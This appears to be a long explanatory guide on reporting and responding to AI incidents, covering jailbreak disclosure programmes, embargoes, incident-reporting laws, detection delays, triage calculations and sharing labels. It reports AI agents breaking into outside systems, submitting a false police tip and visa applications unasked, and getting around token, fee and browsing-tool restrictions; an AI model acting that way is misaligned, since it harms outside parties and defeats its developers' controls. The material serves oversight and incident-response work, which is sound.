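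| What follows? | Retraining, redesign or a change to the stated purpose | A limited embargo, shared data for better filters, then publication |

The clearinghouse is the better design for a jailbreak that affects several companies, because if one developer blocked it and the finder then published it, the other companies' users would be exposed. Cattell and colleagues' framework suits the dosage error better, because the main question there is whether the behaviour counts as a flaw.

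Barton-Cooper and Gleave direct much of their criticism at the non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Unlike an embargo, these agreements can last indefinitely, and they don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second developer. Outside such programmes, finders may get no answer. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better treatment of finders, but the contract terms they quote support their complaint.

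Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If so, a short embargo gives developers time to make a useful fix. If Google is right, the jailbreak would still work when the embargo expired, and the finder would face the same decision about disclosure again.

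A partial fix may be enough to set an end date for the embargo. The developers could agree to lift it after 30 days, or once the jailbreak succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts. The finder could then describe the method in general terms and withhold the exact prompts, which is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. This works less well for downloadable models, because the developer can't update the copies people already have.

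### Sharing arrangements that already exist

No full clearinghouse operates yet, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe several partial arrangements:

- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want it to publish how much its members use the agreement.
- Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks that get hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it on a date coordinated with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The programme does not pay.
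- Anthropic has also published a severity scale for such jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.
- The FLARE-AI reporting form can send a report directly into CERT/CC's coordination process.

The forum's agreement lets developers warn one another, but a developer outside the forum would have to find out some other way. Anthropic's programme relies on the finder to contact everyone else. CERT/CC has the most experience of notifying many vendors at once, though mostly about software they can patch.

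### Notice to people already harmed

An embargo is meant to keep attackers from learning about a flaw. When an event has already affected a person or organisation, they need *notice*, a direct message explaining what happened and what to do. Withholding notice doesn't protect victims from an attacker who already has access, and it delays them in changing passwords, checking records or warning customers.

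The same incident may call for both immediate private notice and delayed public disclosure. When OpenAI discovered that its agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal, it needed to tell the portal's owner, Services Australia, immediately, but the portal's weakness could stay secret until the agency repaired it. OpenAI's wish to give a full account first might have justified delaying a public report, but not delaying the warning to Services Australia.

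A vendor that discovers attacks on a popular program may not know everyone who runs it, so a public warning is the only way to reach them all. Even a warning that leaves out how the attack works hints to attackers where to look, and AI makes that hint more useful than it once was. But if attackers are already using the flaw, the people who run the program have more to gain from the warning than attackers do.

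## Deadlines: an early notice or a complete account

OpenAI investigated for at least four weeks before it told Services Australia about the Medicare portal, and its email was still wrong about whether the agent had taken credentials. A longer investigation might have caught the mistake, but the agency would have started its repairs even later.

An early notice lets other people change passwords, check records or switch off an agent, but it may be wrong about what happened, so some people may take burdensome precautions for nothing. A complete account is better for finding the cause, but it may come too late to prevent any harm.

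In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for security tests in which Claude had reached the internet and entered real systems. To get through that many and disclose quickly, it relied on an AI agent for the search. It reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It described all four incidents on 9 September.

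If Anthropic had waited for the second scan, the public would have learned of the first three incidents 41 days later. Publishing in July was the better choice, although the July account was incomplete and did not help the organisation in the fourth case.

### Staged reporting in cybersecurity law

*Staged reporting* reduces the conflict by splitting the report into a short early notice, one or more updates and a final report. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, healthcare and cloud computing, sets a deadline for each stage.

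Suppose a European hospital discovers at 09:00 UTC on Tuesday 10 November that an AI agent has deleted its appointment records, and it has to cancel operations. It would owe the national authorities three reports:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours: Wednesday 11 November, 09:00 | Whether the hospital suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries may be affected |
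| Incident notification | 72 hours: Friday 13 November, 09:00 | A first assessment of severity and impact, and any indicators of compromise |
| Final report | One month after the notification: about 13 December | A detailed description, the likely root cause, the countermeasures and any effects abroad |

The 24-hour and 72-hour periods both start when the hospital becomes aware of a significant incident. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the hospital sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of dealing with the incident. The authorities should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and offer guidance if the hospital asks.

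NIS2 applies here even though an AI agent caused the damage, because the legal test is what happened to the data and services. But the duty to report falls on the hospital, so the model's developer may never hear about the incident unless the hospital tells it.

Other laws use different deadlines and start the clock at different moments:

| Law | First report | When the clock starts | Later reports |
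| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 (EU, important services) | 24 hours | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | At 72 hours, then a month later |
| DORA (EU, financial firms) | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware | The firm classifies the incident as major | 72 hours after the first report, then a month later |
| GDPR (EU, personal data) | 72 hours where feasible | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | In phases, with no fixed dates |
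| SEC rule of 2023 (US listed companies) | Four business days | The company decides that the incident is material to investors | An amendment once missing details are available |

Under the SEC rule, the deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, so a slow decision delays the report. The rule therefore requires the decision "without unreasonable delay", though companies and regulators may disagree about what is reasonable. DORA's 24-hour limit leaves a similar gap, because a bank that takes longer than 24 hours to classify an incident as major has four hours from the classification to report it.

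"Aware" needs a definition as well. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. Without it, companies would have to report every unusual log entry.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that reports a breach to a regulator must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The hospital should call patients whose operations are on Wednesday morning well before it finishes its 72-hour notification to the regulator.

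### What to ask for at each stage

A staged system works only if the first form is short enough to complete on the first day. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's reporting template with proposals from the OECD and CSET:

| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | EU database number, serial or batch number, and software versions | How people were using it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets |
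| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left for the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
| Who was affected | Mainly users | A wide range of groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions | Affected people and organisations |
| Harm | Type and severity | Type and severity | Type and severity, plus how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

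The Commission's approach to causes suits a first report best, because a hospital that has just lost its records can't yet say whether the model, its instructions or a member of staff was at fault. But its focus on users is a weakness, because patients whose appointments disappeared may never have used the agent, and the Philadelphia police hadn't either.

Reports under all three frameworks include a timeline. The Commission's template has fields for the start, end and detection dates but doesn't define them, so the end date could be when engineers fixed the system or when the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues' template defines the end date as the date the system returned to normal. That is clearer, but the hospital could switch off its agent within minutes while patients waited weeks for new appointments. A form should have separate fields for the date the system returned to normal and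 the date the harm stopped.

Their template also makes the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and the receiving body gives the first report an identifier so that it can link later ones. Here is how the hospital's early warning might look with those labels:

```
Report:       early warning; next report due 13 November, 09:00 UTC
What:         appointment records deleted (known)
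Started:      9 November, 22:00 to 23:30 UTC (estimated)
Detected:     10 November, 09:00 UTC (known)
System:       scheduling agent; model version (unknown)
Cause:        the agent's own action (suspected)
Malicious:    no evidence so far, but possible
Precaution:   other users should remove the agent's power to delete
```

The notice leaves several questions open, but another hospital could act on the last line immediately.

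The template's form for initial and follow-up reports has no field for when the developer told the affected party. A regulator who received the form would know when the developer detected the incident, but could not work out how long the developer then took to tell the affected party.

### Deadlines for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train the largest AI models. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which means one of the following:

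- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
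- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The EU's AI Act uses the term *serious incident*, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

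| Rule | What counts | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
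| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | In New York, the developer determines that an incident occurred | State officials, which in New York means an office in the Department of Financial Services | In New York, annual reports by that office |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Under the code, the developer learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing routinely |
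| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident | The national market surveillance authority | Nothing routinely |
| White House task force's statement | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Unspecified | Federal officials | The task force told Anthropic to be fully open with the public |

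The EU AI Act lets providers of "high-risk" systems send an incomplete first report and complete it later. These are the systems the EU regulates most closely because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants.

The voluntary code for general-purpose models makes more use of staged reporting. The first report is due within two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

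California allows a developer to amend its report but sets no timetable for updates. A single report after 15 days is useful for oversight, but much too slow for someone who needs to change a password. New York's 72-hour deadline is better, but still three times as long as the hospital's under NIS2.

In September 2026 OpenAI also set itself voluntary targets, which press reports gave as six and 12 business days. With weekends included, six business days is at least eight calendar days and 12 is at least 16, slightly longer than California's ordinary limit.

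### When nobody notices for months

Nearly all these deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident or decides that one has happened. They don't limit the time before that, which was most of the delay in the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip at 11:27 pm local time on 18 July. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and one of the pages was the police department's site for unsolved murders. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no homicide detective received it.

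The first of the 20 visa applications took even longer to come to light. Curi and colleagues report that the model submitted one in May and the other 19 in August, and that Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October.

| Event | Occurrence | Detection | Notification | Occurrence to notification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
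| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 130 to 160 days |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |

The police tip came after an 81-day delay, and 72 of those days had passed before Anthropic knew about the incident. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied, the notice would have been due on 1 October, which would have reduced the delay to 75 days. Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit. The police department rightly emphasised detection when it complained about a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", though the delay was closer to three months.

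Anthropic could still have written to the police sooner after 28 September. The police needed only the date, the text of the tip and a request to disregard it, and Anthropic could have provided these without nine days of investigation.

The company then told the police on Wednesday, the State Department on Thursday, and the White House task force and the public on Friday. The order was sensible because the police and the State Department had the most immediate use for the information. Anthropic's Friday account also covered models that had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic considered all of these much less severe than the four intrusions it had described in September.

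Such behaviour is easy to miss because a visa application or police tip looks like ordinary web traffic, and nothing stops working afterwards. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic find it.

A law can push companies to detect incidents sooner by counting the reporting deadline from when they *should* have known. US health privacy rules, for example, treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence, and require notice to patients within 60 days of that date. The same test would be harder to apply to AI agents, because there is little agreement yet on how much monitoring is reasonable.

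Another approach is for developers to set targets for their average time to detection. Sidhu and colleagues recommend this in their monitoring guidelines, along with consequences such as an outside audit if a developer misses its target. But an average can hide the worst cases:

```
99 incidents detected after 1 day, and 1 after 72 days

average = (99 × 1 + 1 × 72) / 100 = 1.71 days
```

The average would make a developer with this record look excellent even though one victim had waited more than ten weeks. It also leaves out incidents the developer hasn't found. Companies should therefore also publish the longest delay and describe how much of their agents' activity they searched.

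Strict penalties for slow detection could backfire. Anthropic found January's intrusion by reviewing old transcripts, and a company that expected a fine for each old incident it found would have a reason not to look. Penalising poor monitoring would be better than penalising the discovery of old incidents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the legal thresholds

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and publicly named its models the next day, sooner than even a 72-hour deadline would have required. It remained unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report the intrusion at all.

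According to GovAI, California officials said that the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold. This is unsurprising given the definition, since nobody died or was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI would have had to report on that ground only if the agents had deceived the company and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

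The new laws in New York and Illinois would probably have made no difference to whether past AI breakouts were reported. An earlier version of New York's law defined incidents by harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, which includes some cases where nobody has been harmed yet. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met these states' threshold, so a shorter deadline alone would not have produced a report on any of them.

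OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta note that the intrusion arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. The voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack. Counting from 20 July, the first report would have been due on 25 July.

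The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep their models secure, and the AI Office could examine whether OpenAI met those duties even if the intrusion was not a "serious incident". Its response therefore doesn't settle whether the report was compulsory. Still, the notification gave European officials an account to question, which California's law did not guarantee to state officials.

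A threshold based on harm will miss events like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents did something alarming but caused limited damage. The voluntary US guidance would easily cover it because, as Hoefer explains, the guidance counts control incidents even if they affect nobody outside the company.

The police tip is a harder case under that test, because Anthropic's instructions did not forbid form submissions. If a reporting duty depends only on the limits an operator set, a company with vague instructions will have fewer incidents to report than a careful competitor. Lawmakers could avoid this by also counting any uninstructed action that affects an outsider's system without permission. That would cover the tip, the visa applications, the Medicare portal and Hugging Face.

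### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published in September 2026, argues that existing rules don't reliably bring incidents to light or make sure that other developers learn from them. The public had heard about the recent cases through independent researchers, government testers, companies that agents had broken into and the developers' own announcements. Kara makes seven recommendations:

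1. Make developers report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

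The second recommendation matters most for the cases in this section, since nearly all of them happened during tests or internal work rather than in a product customers were using. California's report form must already show whether an incident was connected with internal use, but only if the incident meets the high threshold for harm or catastrophic risk.

Independent investigation would address a weakness in the EU's rules. GovAI points out that they don't require an outside investigation, or require developers to share their findings with competitors. So the AI Office may learn why the Hugging Face intrusion happened while another developer keeps making the same mistake.

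None of the seven recommendations limits how long detection may take. Better attribution and record-keeping would help indirectly, because an organisation that could identify an agent in its own logs might notice the problem before the developer did. The Philadelphia police, for example, might then have learned in July that an Anthropic agent had sent the tip.

### Objections to wider reporting

A broader duty would create more work for companies and regulators. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden would be heaviest if officials had to review every report by hand. They also give the main argument for a broader duty, which is that failures too small to report individually can add up to serious harm. The medical chatbot's dosage error could badly hurt a patient somewhere every week, even if it never did so at a particular hospital.

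Over-reporting is a danger. In Anthropic's second search, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Claude's review found the four intrusions the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. If a rule had required a report for every flagged transcript, officials would have received about 2.3 million reports for each serious incident.

European data protection law sets a low threshold for reporting, requiring organisations to report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The law firm DLA Piper counted more than 400 reports a day across Europe by early 2026. Officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may overlook an important one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting reports to breaches likely to create a high risk and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

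Different deadlines for different events would help. A developer could have 24 hours to report an agent that is still active on someone else's system, 72 hours to report one that has stopped, and three months to submit a summary of its near misses. It could also group repeated failures, so that the 20 visa applications would appear in one report with 20 dates. Most of the flagged transcripts would not qualify even as near misses.

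The objection about liability is harder to answer. A company that reports within 24 hours will sometimes be wrong, and it may worry that a plaintiff will use the mistake against it. Criminal liability is less of a concern in the United States. Fischer and Presta observe that prosecutors under the main federal hacking law must prove intentional access without authorisation, which is difficult when an agent acted by itself. But civil claims are possible, and ABC News reports that the Hugging Face intrusion has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

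NIS2 offers limited protection, in that notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. GovAI's proposed pilot could go further and protect honest errors in an early notice if the company corrected them promptly. The protection should not cover the harm itself, or a developer could escape responsibility for a careless test by reporting it quickly. It should also depend on the company telling the affected party, since the company could otherwise satisfy the regulator without informing the victim.

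US federal officials have not yet settled any of these details. The White House task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the participants discussed no new laws or rules. Companies must therefore report "immediately" without a definition of when that period begins or guidance on how incomplete the first report may be.

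## Deciding whether to act on an incomplete report

A deadline can make a company report sooner, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the report. Suppose the finder in the customer files case sends the business that runs the agent a screenshot and a few lines that look like a mail log. The agent may keep sending files while the business waits for proof, but switching it off after every strange email would often leave customers without support.

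### Declaring an incident early

Security teams often face this choice, and they usually start responding before they are sure. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3, 2025) is a guide for these teams from NIST, the US standards institute. It recommends that an organisation write down in advance what counts as an incident, then compare those criteria with the "known and assumed characteristics" of what it sees. The business can therefore declare an incident on the assumption that the screenshot is genuine.

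NIST also recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred. The review should be quick. An engineer could spend ten minutes checking the mail server's log for unfamiliar addresses, and the business could act on its assumption if the log was unavailable.

NIST suggests considering appointing a lead for each incident. Many technology companies always do, following a system that Californian firefighters developed in the 1970s. The lead, called the *incident commander*, makes decisions while others do repairs and talk to outsiders. The commander needs permission to switch off the agent at 3 am without finding an executive first, so the organisation should settle beforehand who has that authority.

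*Playbooks*, which are written steps for common types of incident, also save time. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts for *AI Security Priorities*, and incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

### A provisional severity

The commander gives the incident a severity level so that people know how fast to act. The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, published in 2016, has six levels based on the incident's effect on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

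| Level | Name | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Trivial, or nobody has substantiated the event |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | Possible |
| 3 | High | Likely to be demonstrable |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to be significant |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to widespread critical services, the government's stability or American lives |

Because the levels describe likely effects, officials can choose one before they know the actual damage. But the scale is national, so a leak at one business would probably be level 0 or 1 however much it hurt the customers. A business therefore needs its own, finer scale. Each rating should state when it will be reviewed, for example "severity 2, provisional, review at 11:00 UTC".

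NIST lists several things to consider, including how important the affected system is, what has happened to its data and how easily the organisation could recover. The team can leave intent until later. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) excludes it from its criteria because people can rarely establish it during triage. The paper also argues that severity scales should take account of who is affected, since the same chatbot reply can do much more harm to someone who already has psychosis.

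Early estimates can easily be too low. NIST warns that a team that looks only at the known target may miss the same activity elsewhere. If the log shows that the agent emailed files to one stranger, the engineer should search for others before anyone lowers the rating.

### Containment that can be undone

*Containment* means stopping an incident from spreading. NIST suggests considering how long each measure is meant to last, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution. When few facts are known, it makes sense to start with measures that are easy to reverse.

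| Action | How easily staff can undo it | Cost if the report is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the agent ask a person before it sends email | In minutes | Slower replies |
| Cut off the agent's email access | In minutes | No email support for a while |
| Replace the agent's passwords and keys | The old ones are gone, but staff can issue more | Other programs that use them may stop |
| Wipe the agent's server and rebuild it | They can't | Days of work and lost evidence |

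The business could take either of the first two steps within minutes of reading the message. It should copy the logs before trying the fourth.

A team may also be tempted to leave an intruder active and watch it to gather more evidence. NIST cautions that this delay can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems. A developer may likewise be tempted to leave a misbehaving agent running to find out why it is misbehaving.

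### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares the cost of acting with the loss that it is likely to prevent:

```
act if  p × L > C

p = probability that the report is true
L = loss that acting now would avert if the report is true
C = cost of acting, whether or not the report is true
```

Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold, so the business should act if p is greater than C / L. L includes only the loss that acting can still prevent. Files the agent has already sent don't count, because cutting off its email access won't bring them back.

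In this example with invented figures, five of the last 100 similar messages to the business were true, so a new message starts with a 5% probability of being true. (Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, reported a similar real rate in July 2025, when he wrote that about 5% of that year's security reports had proved genuine.) The new message includes the correct name of an internal file. Half of true reports contain a detail like this, but only 5% of false ones do, so such a detail is ten times as likely to appear if the report is true.

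```
starting odds                         5 : 95
after the evidence (× 10)            50 : 95
probability             50 / (50 + 95) ≈ 34%

cost of cutting off email access           1
loss averted if the report is true        20
threshold                        1 / 20 = 5%
```

The business should cut off the agent's email access now and investigate while it is off. The report is still about twice as likely to be false as true, so a false alarm wouldn't mean the decision was wrong. If the business did this for 100 such reports, it would spend 100 and prevent losses of about 690.

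The figures are guesses, but the decision does not depend on their being exact. If the starting probability were 1%, the same evidence would raise it to about 9%, which is still above the threshold. Containment would have to cost nearly seven times as much before the business should wait.

The same reasoning applies to the Medicare portal. Services Australia found OpenAI's email on a Friday and began validating the claim the following Monday. The portal published statistics, so closing it for the weekend would presumably have done little harm beyond inconveniencing some researchers. Closing it would have been reasonable even if the agency thought the email was probably a scam.

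### Two reports from one source

An hour later, a news site also reports the leak. If its reporter has found a stranger who received the files, that is new evidence. If this evidence is ten times more likely when the leak is real than when it isn't, the odds that the leak is real rise to 500 to 95, a probability of 84%.

If the reporter only read the finder's post, the article is circular reporting and the probability should stay at 34%. Multiplying the odds by ten again would raise it to 84%, even though the only evidence is still a single screenshot.

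Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Two customers who each received somebody else's files are nearly independent witnesses, while two members of the same chat group may both be repeating what a third member said. The receiver can ask each person how they found out about the incident.

Counting the screenshot twice would not change the decision about the agent's email, because 34% and 84% are both far above the 5% threshold. It would change decisions about actions with thresholds between 34% and 84%, and those actions tend to be hard to undo.

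### Irreversible and public actions

Suppose that wiping the server would cost 10 and, if the report is true, would avert a loss of 20. Wiping is then worthwhile only if the probability that the report is true exceeds 50%. At 34%, the business should leave the server alone, but someone who had counted the screenshot twice would wipe the server and might destroy logs that could show whether the report is true.

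Even a probability above the threshold may not justify an irreversible step if better information is coming. Suppose the probability is 60%, a check tomorrow will settle the matter, and the business has disconnected the server so that waiting costs nothing:

```
wipe now                      0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2
check, then wipe if true      0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6
```

Checking first is better because the business avoids a pointless wipe in the 40% of cases in which the report is false.

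A public accusation needs a slightly different calculation because it does most of its damage only if it is wrong. The business should act if p is greater than C / (C + L), where C is the damage a false claim would do and L is the loss a true warning would avert. If C is 60 and L is 20 for a claim that a supplier's product leaks files, the threshold is 60 / 80, or 75%. The business can avoid much of this risk by claiming less, for example by saying "We have switched off our agent's email while we check a report", which is true whatever the check finds.

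Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A nurse can't take back a wrong dose, so a hospital that hears about the chatbot's reported dosage error should ask staff to check doses by hand, even if it thinks the report is probably mistaken.

### More reports than anyone can check

A large developer or a popular software project may have hundreds of reports to consider, and NIST advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive.

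Software vulnerability counts give an idea of the load. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed steady. For vulnerabilities discovered by AI, the share is about 1%, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

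A team that treated every CVE as an emergency would therefore spend nearly all its time on flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. But a team that waits to see which flaws attackers choose will often act too late, because *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that teams should set priorities using evidence of exploitation, the exposure of their own systems and the likely effect on the business. The first two help estimate p, and the third helps estimate L.

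Checking a report also takes staff away from other reports. One way to rank them is by the expected loss averted for each hour of checking. These figures are invented:

| Report | Chance it is true | Loss averted if true | Hours to check | Expected loss averted per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund agent pays every claim twice | 20% | 50 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Support agent emails customer files | 34% | 20 | 2 | 3.4 |
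| Chatbot swears when a user asks it to | 90% | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The report most likely to be true comes last because little depends on it. The refund report comes first even though it is probably false, since a quick look at the payment records would settle it.

### AI-written reports and the people who read them

AI has made reports easier to write, but people still have to check most of them. In 2025 many maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, complained of long, confidently worded reports about flaws that did not exist. The curl project stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to send such reports.

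Quality has improved since then. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a change from "mostly slop" to "high-quality bug reports". But even good reports take time to check, and Anthropic has sent thousands through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of these findings. By 2 November, 217 were marked fixed, and maintainers had received another 4,866. Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives a better figure for fixes, 629 out of 5,087 reports, because it includes fixes that maintainers released without replying. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sets of numbers and points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. On either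 count, at least 87% of the reports are still waiting for a fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between September and November the ledger gained 4,613 findings but only 15 fixes. Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned in September that other people would find the same flaws while the reports were pending.

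Anthropic reports that outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, counting duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

Curl's experience suggests that this can be a lot of work. Of 34 Anthropic reports that the project published, it judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be real but of low severity, with nine still to assess. Only 24% of the 25 reports it had judged were therefore real vulnerabilities. Curl is unusually well examined, so the share may be higher for other projects. The senders' severity ratings also need checking. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

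Maintainers have responded by limiting what they accept privately. Since 26 October, curl has taken low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, which anyone can read and help check. This saves the security team time, but a finder who underestimates a serious flaw will reveal it to attackers. Some other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Senders can also do more of the checking. Cornelißen's scanning service reviews each finding and includes a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That rate is far better than Glasswing's, though it is self-reported and comes from a small operation.

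A demonstration helps only if the receiver runs it, on an isolated machine. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers review attack code published online. Fake AI-written code is now common for well-known flaws, but the researchers most often reject an entry because it contains no attack code.

A detailed account of an AI incident used to take effort to invent, so detail was some evidence of honesty. A chatbot can now write a plausible story about a rogue agent in seconds, with timestamps and log entries, so such detail may be barely more likely in a true report than in a false one. Rejecting every report that AI helped write would still be a mistake, because honest finders use AI too. A receiver should give more weight to details it can check against its own records, such as the name of an internal file.

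### Markings for sharing and for reliability

The business may want to pass the report to its supplier, other customers or the police. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that the sender uses to show how widely a report may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may see the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
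| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source. The label goes directly before the information, and in an email it should also be in the subject line.

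The TLP definitions work better for security teams than for AI incidents. "Clients" means people who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, so an AI developer with a TLP:AMBER report shouldn't assume it may forward the report to everyone who uses its model. If nobody has defined the "community" for TLP:GREEN, it means the cybersecurity community, which leaves out nurses at most hospitals. A sender can avoid these problems by naming the intended readers or splitting the report. In the customer files case, the finder could mark the logs TLP:AMBER+STRICT and the advice to turn off email access TLP:CLEAR.

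A TLP:RED label can stop a report from being useful, because a manager who receives the report needs the sender's permission to show it to the engineer who would switch the agent off. The manager should ask for that permission immediately. TLP labels also don't override freedom of information laws, so a company that emails a government agency can't rely on one to keep the email private.

A TLP label doesn't indicate whether a report is true, though secrecy can make a rumour sound more important. To assess how far to trust a report, intelligence services use the Admiralty code, which combines a letter for the source's reliability with a number for the claim's credibility.

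| Source | Claim |
| --- | --- |
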